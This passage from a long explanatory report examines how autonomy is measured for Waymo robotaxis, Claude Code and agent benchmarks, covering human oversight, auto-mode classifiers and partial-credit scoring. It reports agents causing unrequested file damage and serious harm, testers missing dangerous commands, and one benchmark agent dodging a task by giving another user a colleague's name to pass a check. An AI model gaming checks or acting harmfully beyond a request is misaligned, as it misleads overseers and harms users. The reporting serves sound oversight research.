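The left side is the number of requests per hour from the two groups of cars, and the right side is the number 30 helpers can answer. The solution is $W = 10$, so each car in the blackout drives for five minutes and then stands still for ten, and about 200 of the 300 are stationary at any moment. Another 100 cars are stationary in the rest of the city, where the lights still work, because they depend on the same helpers. An hour of these delays would barely change the company's average for the year.

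The company could double its staff, but it would pay most of them to wait for the next emergency. It could also reduce the number of requests. If the cars in the blackout needed help only once every 20 minutes of driving, about 26 helpers would be busy and a typical wait would be a few seconds.

Waymo's changes are mainly of this second kind. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark intersections with fewer requests for help, and a sudden rise in such requests alerts its staff. These measures should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in an earthquake or a phone network failure, when cars would need help with different problems or have no connection. Zoox has a more general remedy: it puts fewer cars on the road when its helpers are busy. But a company has to do this early. In San Francisco, the city received the most reports between 6 and 8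 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

Stalled cars can also make each other harder to move. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a helper might have to move one car before another could follow. An approach that treats each car as independent can't easily do this. Human drivers get stuck in gridlock too, but a thousand of them can each judge a dark intersection at the same time, without sharing 30 helpers.

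### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Remote assistance depends on the software detecting when it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may drive into it without sending a request. Nobody at Waymo watches the cars continuously, so the error goes unnoticed unless someone on the road sees it.

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in every lane. On November 11 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The order applies to both the commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will stand until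 Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Safety problems had already halted the company's freeway rides once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, the formal US procedure for reporting and correcting a safety defect, and one of them still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

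Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars also continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But the incidents reduced the area in which it could operate. Suppose that construction zones make up 1% of freeway miles and that a car drives the other 99% perfectly. Its score by miles is 99%, but if the regulator will not accept how it drives in the remaining 1%, it may not be allowed to drive on freeways at all. The company could try to route its cars around every closure, but it would need a reliable, current record of where the closures are.

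### Injury crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's own evidence strongly suggests that its cars are less likely than human drivers to hurt someone, and neither the power cut nor the freeway ban shows otherwise. In more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, according to the same Fortune article. In an earlier comparison, included in Waymo's letter to Markey, the cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the first 127 million miles.

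The calculation compares two rates:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo's injury crashes per mile}}{\text{human drivers' injury crashes per mile}}$$

The difficult part is estimating the human crash rate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, explain the company's method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divide the number of police-recorded crashes in the counties where Waymo operates by the miles people drove there. They restrict the data to similar vehicles and roads, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human crash count, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal government.

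Sceptics may question the correction for unreported crashes because it raises the human drivers' estimated crash rate. If the 2026 comparison uses the same correction, leaving it out would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%, and the cars would still be far safer than the average driver.

This is a much better measure than autonomous miles because it counts harm directly and compares the cars with the drivers they might replace. A company can't improve it by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, or by classifying a request for help as routine. An injury is also harder to overlook than a car drifting out of its lane. The weighting by district partly corrects for differences in road difficulty, which distort miles per disengagement.

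But the result is an average over very different situations. Suppose human drivers have the same crash rate everywhere. If a driverless fleet had ten times as many crashes as human drivers in 1% of its miles and 92% fewer in the other 99%, it would still have 82% fewer overall. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are that dangerous anywhere, but the overall figure could not rule it out. A regulator deciding about freeway construction zones needs crash figures for those zones.

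Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, in a little over three trillion miles of driving. That rate implies only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

The crash rate also reflects the help available to the cars, since people were on call throughout those miles. It is the right measure for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi, but it does not show how well the cars would perform without that help. It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a collision. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo representative began the March hearing by telling the city's supervisors that its cars had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes there than human drivers. That figure does not count the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the power cut, because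 the car in its way had not hit anyone.

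## Human interventions in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, and its user can approve its actions one at a time, interrupt it or leave it alone. A robotaxi's remote helper waits for the car to request help, but a Claude Code user also chooses how closely to watch. Interventions can therefore become less frequent because the agent makes fewer errors or because the user notices fewer of them.

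Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code. It does not measure how many errors they miss, but several experiments from later in 2026 do.

### Whole sessions and single actions

The study uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but this is one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link their requests into sessions, so it analyzed a sample of 998,481 separate tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or sending a message.

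The researchers could not read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify how complex each task was, whether a person was involved, why the work stopped and how risky each action was. Anthropic checked these classifications against internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the study's figures for human involvement are upper bounds. A customer may also have staff who review an agent's work later, which the API data would not show.

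### How long the agent works before it stops

In Claude Code, a turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a similar pattern in its own Claude Code data, where the median session lasted one minute and the longest 0.1% lasted more than an hour.

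The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work. It argues that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

Turn length is a poor measure of ability in any case. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. An agent that guesses wrongly what the user wants and works on it for 40 minutes records a longer turn than one that asks after 30 seconds and then finishes in ten minutes. (METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem, because it measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs.)

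The amount of work Claude does per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. A novice's prompt typically led Claude to take about five actions, and an expert's about 12. The difference shrank but remained after controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value and the model family. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, so an agent that works alone for 45 minutes may well be carrying out a person's plan.

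Anthropic can also lengthen turns by changing a setting. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it changed files or ran commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second model, a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Some of the difference may arise because people choose auto mode for longer jobs, but most of it presumably comes from removing the permission prompts.

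An earlier version, released on July 1, let the agent carry on if the user had not answered its question after 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). This change would have reduced the number of times the agent had to wait for a person without making it any better at working without the answer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is.

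### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9%. Both increases can result from a change in how people supervise the agent. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once approvals are off, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent while it works. Anthropic describes this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention.

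That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The analysis covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. And some people may turn approvals off because they are tired of them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Since August, the share of sessions without manual approval has become even harder to interpret, because many users get auto mode without choosing it.

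In the API data, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This difference probably doesn't mean that Claude is better at complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

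Interruptions are also only part of what supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, monitor it in real time and review the result afterwards. A developer who writes a careful plan may never need to interrupt the agent, but has still given it a lot of help.

### Errors and the share that someone notices

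If a supervisor intervenes once for each error they notice, then

$$\text{interventions} = \text{errors} \times \text{share noticed} + \text{interventions without an error}$$

and the unnoticed errors are silent failures:

$$\text{silent failures} = \text{errors} \times (1 - \text{share noticed})$$

Two hypothetical agents each do 100 tasks and make at most one error per task. Their supervisors step in only when they notice an error.

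| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 20 |
| Share noticed | 90% | 30% |
| Interventions | 9 | 6 |
| Silent failures | 1 | 14 |
| Tasks done without help | 91% | 94% |
| Tasks done correctly without help | 90% | 80% |

Agent B has the higher autonomy share even though it makes twice as many errors as Agent A and leaves 14 in the finished work, compared with Agent A's one. Silent failures account for the difference between the last two rows.

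Interventions that aren't prompted by an error can distort the comparison in the other direction. If Agent A's supervisor also interrupts five times to change the requirements, its count rises from 9 to 14 and it looks even worse. Such interruptions are common. In at least 19% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Another 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, including facts the agent may have had no way to know, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

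The formula also helps in judging Anthropic's most encouraging result. Among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Suppose Claude made six errors per session throughout, and staff noticed 90% of them in August but only 55% in December. Interventions would fall by the same amount even though the agent had not improved, and silent failures would rise from 0.6 to 2.7 per session.

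That probably doesn't fully explain the fall in interventions, because Claude's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled over the same period. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and it could easily have missed the same errors as the staff. Success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. In the June study of 400,000 sessions, users with at least intermediate expertise achieved at least partial success 91–92% of the time, but met Anthropic's strictest standard, which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code, only 28–33% of the time. The agent very likely improved between August and December, but the evidence for that is the success rate, and the fall in interventions adds little to it.

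### How often people catch an agent's errors

The largest of the 2026 experiments suggests that people who approve an agent's actions one by one miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands as they went. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

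Testers' attention also declined. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An agent that proposed dangerous commands at a steady rate would therefore seem to need less than a third as many interventions late in the session as early on. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and developers might be more careful with their own projects.

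The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, while people stopped about 14%. It missed only six of the 143 that people caught, so adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. If the classifier replaces the human reviewer, human interventions fall from about 14 per 100 of these commands to almost none and the system becomes much safer, but the agent still proposes just as many dangerous commands. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to justify the new default.

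High approval rates in ordinary use are consistent with this but do not prove carelessness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Most prompts probably concern routine commands that deserve approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that even harmless prompts use up attention that users need for dangerous ones. A system that requests approval for 500 actions a day may therefore be less safe than one that requests it for five.

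Finished code is also hard to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. Although the programmers had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

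Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment people were no better at finding hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. People could notice an even smaller share in ordinary work, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks here, and people probably check less carefully when errors are rare, as Bainbridge's account of plant operators suggests.

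People may also have far more output to check than they can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If agents produce more while review time stays the same, people are likely to notice a smaller share of the errors, and the autonomy share could rise for that reason alone.

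One way to avoid this problem is to set a target quality for the finished work and measure how much human review is needed to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review about a third more of one system's work than of the other's (39.2% versus 29.6%).

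### When the agent stops to ask

Claude also stops by itself to ask questions. It does so more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic gives these as the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stops | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
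| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Each question an agent asks shortens a turn and adds a human contribution to the session, so an agent that asks more looks less autonomous. But even a very skilled agent can't work out a password that nobody gave it, or which of two sensible designs a client prefers, so asking in these cases is part of doing the job well. If a wrong guess has probability $p$ and takes $C$ minutes to repair, and a question takes $q$ minutes, the agent should ask whenever $pC > q$. With a two-minute question and an hour of repairs, it should ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above 1 in 30.

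A well-timed question should not count against an agent's capability, but the time someone spends answering it should be subtracted from any estimate of the labour the agent saves. An unnecessary question should lower the estimates of both. For example, an agent that asks the user for test results it could have produced by running the tests has failed at part of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, but its figures do not measure how often this happens.

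Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for human input than working. This waiting may be reasonable, since an idle agent usually costs less than paying a programmer for an hour of repairs, and an agent trained to avoid waiting might guess more often.

Users seem to pay more attention when Claude asks about something substantial. According to Anthropic, they reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections may be requests for small changes, but the difference suggests that users who approve commands by reflex still read plans.

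Even so, a person who makes the final choice may not be adding much judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyze data with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The practitioners, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the agent was not a mistake, since either option was reasonable. But Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, and in many of those cases the agent may largely have settled a decision that is logged as the user's.

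### Rare actions that can't be undone

A supervisor who notices an error late can often still repair it if the action was reversible. In the February study, only 0.8% of tool calls on the public API appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

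These figures are reassuring about a typical action, but 0.8% is one action in 125, and an agent can take hundreds of actions in a long task. Almost half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where an agent may make many small, easily reversed edits. If all the irreversible actions were in other fields, they would make up about 1.6% of the actions there. Anthropic warns that "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier", meaning uses that combine high risk with high autonomy. The riskier groups of actions included retrieving patients' medical records and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Many of the riskiest were probably security tests, but Anthropic could not tell for certain which actions had real consequences.

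*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents seriously damaging files in real use and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper covers only reports of damage, so it does not show how often automatic approval leads to such damage.

Approving each action by hand doesn't guarantee safety either. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work. The February study had already advised regulators not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether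 people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live software that customers depend on, because the classifier can miss things too.

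## Benchmarks that give credit for part of a task

Claude Code users seldom have a correct result to compare the agent's work with, which is partly why they miss so many errors in review. A benchmark largely avoids this problem because it is a fixed set of tasks whose designers have decided in advance how to recognise a good result. They can count errors that a user would have missed, but they still have to decide how to score a run that completes only part of a task.

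Under the simplest scoring rule, all or nothing, the agent scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Designers can instead divide the task into milestones, called checkpoints, and give the agent points for each one it reaches. A person who knows the work can also judge whether the result is good enough to use. If an agent gets nine of a report's ten parts right, it scores 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 90% with ten equal checkpoints. An editor might publish the report after ten minutes of repairs or throw it away, depending on which part is wrong.

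The choice of what to count can change which agent looks best. *FilingLoop* (2026) tests agents on reviewing and revising companies' public filings. Its own two agents, Fixed and Evolving, each ran 379 of 380 tasks to the end, but Fixed met every requirement in only 15 tasks and Evolving in only 19. Evolving met more individual requirements than any other agent, 1,705. An outside agent running Claude Opus had the most fully successful tasks, with 20. Evolving led again on the still stricter count of whole companies, with two, while the outside agents had none.

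### TheAgentCompany's checkpoints

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration. The agent has a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and can message colleagues played by a language model. Each checkpoint carries points according to its importance. If $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 when the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

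$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

An unfinished task therefore always scores less than half. In one example, the agent has to wrap up a sprint, a short planning period in a software project:

| Checkpoint | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 | 1 |
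| Download the code and run a script that measures test coverage | 1 | 2 |
| Write a summary report and share it | 0 | 2 |
| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 0 | 1 |

The agent downloaded the code but failed to run the script and never produced the report. It earned 4 of 8 points and received a score of 25%.

In the first results, from December 2024, the best agent completed 24.0% of tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) identifies that agent's model as Claude 3.5. In a later revision of the benchmark's paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, completing 30.3% of tasks and scoring 39.3% with partial credit. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are out of date.

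Gemini's two results differ by only nine points because the formula halves the credit for unfinished work. Without the halving, the average share of points earned per task would be $2 \times 39.3 - 30.3$, or about 48%. The agent earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it did not finish. Someone could therefore say that the agent did 30%, 39% or 48% of the work in the same runs.

None of those figures is a share of working time. In another task, the agent has to get a database server running. It earns one point for downloading the code, three for building the program and two for starting the server. An agent that does everything except start the server has four of six points and scores 33%, although the user still has no running server. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) gives a similar warning about a benchmark of research tasks, where a score of 0.80 "does not mean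 '80% quality'" but only that the agent met 80% of the listed requirements.

Agents sometimes avoided the hard part of a task. One couldn't find the colleague it needed to question, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A checkpoint that tested only for a message to someone with that name would have given the agent credit. Agents also did worse on administrative and financial tasks than on programming, although people would find many of the office tasks easier. In some runs, the agent was blocked by a welcome message it couldn't close. A person could have closed it with one click, so a failed task does not always leave much work for a human.

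Some newer benchmarks are stricter about partial credit. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), an agent that fails a step also fails every step that depends on it. *CAP* (2026) separates the critical parts of a task from the rest and averages the scores only if the agent passes the critical parts. *EverydayBench* (2026) counts a task as satisfactory if the overall score is at least 85% and no component falls below a set minimum. These rules help when the designers know which parts are essential.

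Current agents finish far fewer tasks than their partial scores might suggest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks, from parsing company accounts to laying out circuit boards. The table below shows five of its results, and the last column assumes that a completed task scores 100%.

| Model | Tasks completed | Score with partial credit | Average score on uncompleted tasks |
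|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (in Codex) | 29.5% | 58.9% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 26.5% | 22% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed one more task than MiniMax M3.1 Flash but scored ten points lower with partial credit. A customer who needs finished work should slightly prefer Sol. A customer with staff to finish incomplete work might prefer MiniMax, if the points correspond to work the staff would otherwise have to do.

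### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Software benchmarks usually give full credit or none, based on tests of what the code does. These tests are easy to repeat, but they don't check everything that a project's maintainers, the people in charge of it, care about. *Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this difference. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues, or requests for changes, from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had originally taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

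The agent passed all of the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs (with a margin of error of 19 points either way). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand. None was ready to merge, that is, to become part of the project without substantial further work. The defects were:

| Defect | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
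| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These are rough estimates by staff who had not written the original code, and the 26-minute average covers only the four reviewed solutions that had passed.

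Neither 38% nor zero is a good estimate of the labour saved. If the maintainer would have needed 78 minutes and repairs take 42, the agent saves at most 36 minutes, or nearly half the time, and reading its code reduces that saving. Even this estimate may be too high, because experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI in the earlier METR trial from which these issues came.

The two projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent had only basic tools and one attempt. Many of the defects would be easy to fix after a reviewer's comment. A small private script may need no documentation, in which case the test result would be much more accurate.

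The obvious weakness of this study was that METR's own staff did the reviewing. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without being told who had written them. The patches came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. All were attempts to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

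Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate has an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score.

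The gap was about the same when METR instead counted every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so fussy reviewers are not the main explanation. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but they rejected others because the patches broke other code or did not solve the problem.

The agents could not revise their patches in response to comments, as human developers usually do, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved a lot since 2025, so half is probably too pessimistic for today's best ones. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. An all-or-nothing count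 of merged patches would not have shown the progress made by Opus 4.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. Maintainers found this in only one of the 27 issues they checked in METR's sample. But human review has raised some scores considerably. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team declared the CORE-Bench benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 ran with better supporting software and the team corrected a few grading errors by hand.

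### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running an agent once per task can't show whether it would succeed again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of how reliably customer-service agents repeat a success. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent succeeds only if it leaves the company's database in exactly the right state and gives the customer all the necessary information.

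Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of $k$ separate runs, averaged over tasks. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent succeeds on task $t$ with probability $p_t$, independently each time, then

$$\text{pass\^{}k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Compare an erratic agent, which has an 80% chance of solving every task, with a predictable one, which always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest:

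| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Success in all of four runs (pass^4) | 41% | 80% |
| Success in at least one of four runs | 99.8% | 80% |

The erratic agent's pass^4 is $0.8^4$, or 41%. The predictable agent succeeds all four times on 80% of the tasks, so its pass^4 is 80%. Any agent with an average success rate of 80% has a pass^4 between these two values.

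Which agent is more useful depends on whether anyone can recognise a wrong result. If a company can check results reliably and cheaply, it could run the erratic agent up to four times on each request and solve almost everything. Otherwise, a fifth of that agent's results are wrong and nobody knows which. The predictable agent's failures are more like the unreadable envelopes at the Postal Service, because the company can learn which requests the agent can't handle and send them to staff.

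In practice, researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four qualify, so the estimate is 21%. Simply raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

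GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. Reporting pass^8 alongside the average helps show whether a model's success rate varies between tasks, but finding out which tasks it solves reliably still requires looking at the individual results.

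A perfect score on τ-bench doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could return an item without the customer's explicit consent, against company policy, and still leave the database in the correct state.

### Princeton's reliability tests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several kinds of reliability separately from average success. The team, at Princeton University, took its four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them:

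| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How well the agent does when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones |
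| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how harmful the violations are |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but another team had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted each task five times.

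Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

For outcome consistency, the researchers average $(2p_t-1)^2$ over the tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails gets 1, and one that it solves half the time gets 0. The erratic agent in the earlier example would score 0.36 and the predictable one 1. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails a task every time scores 1 on it.

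Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse. This limits how well a company can divide work between agents and people. If an agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its estimate is accurate overall, but people can't use it to choose which answers to check.

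The safety results for the airline tasks are more encouraging. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in every model, and Princeton University reports that severe violations persist. A customer-service agent could raise its average success rate and still occasionally refund a large sum to the wrong person.

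The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere could not hide rare disasters. They calculate it as

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

with a weight of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A company would probably much prefer the second agent if a severe violation meant a deleted database, since that costs far more than four small mistakes.

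The test was also too small to measure very rare errors, with five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 runs, per model. An agent that makes a severe error once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of making none in 130. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to check for violations, and it may have missed some or reported others that did not occur. They also used only one agent set-up per benchmark, and another might be more reliable.

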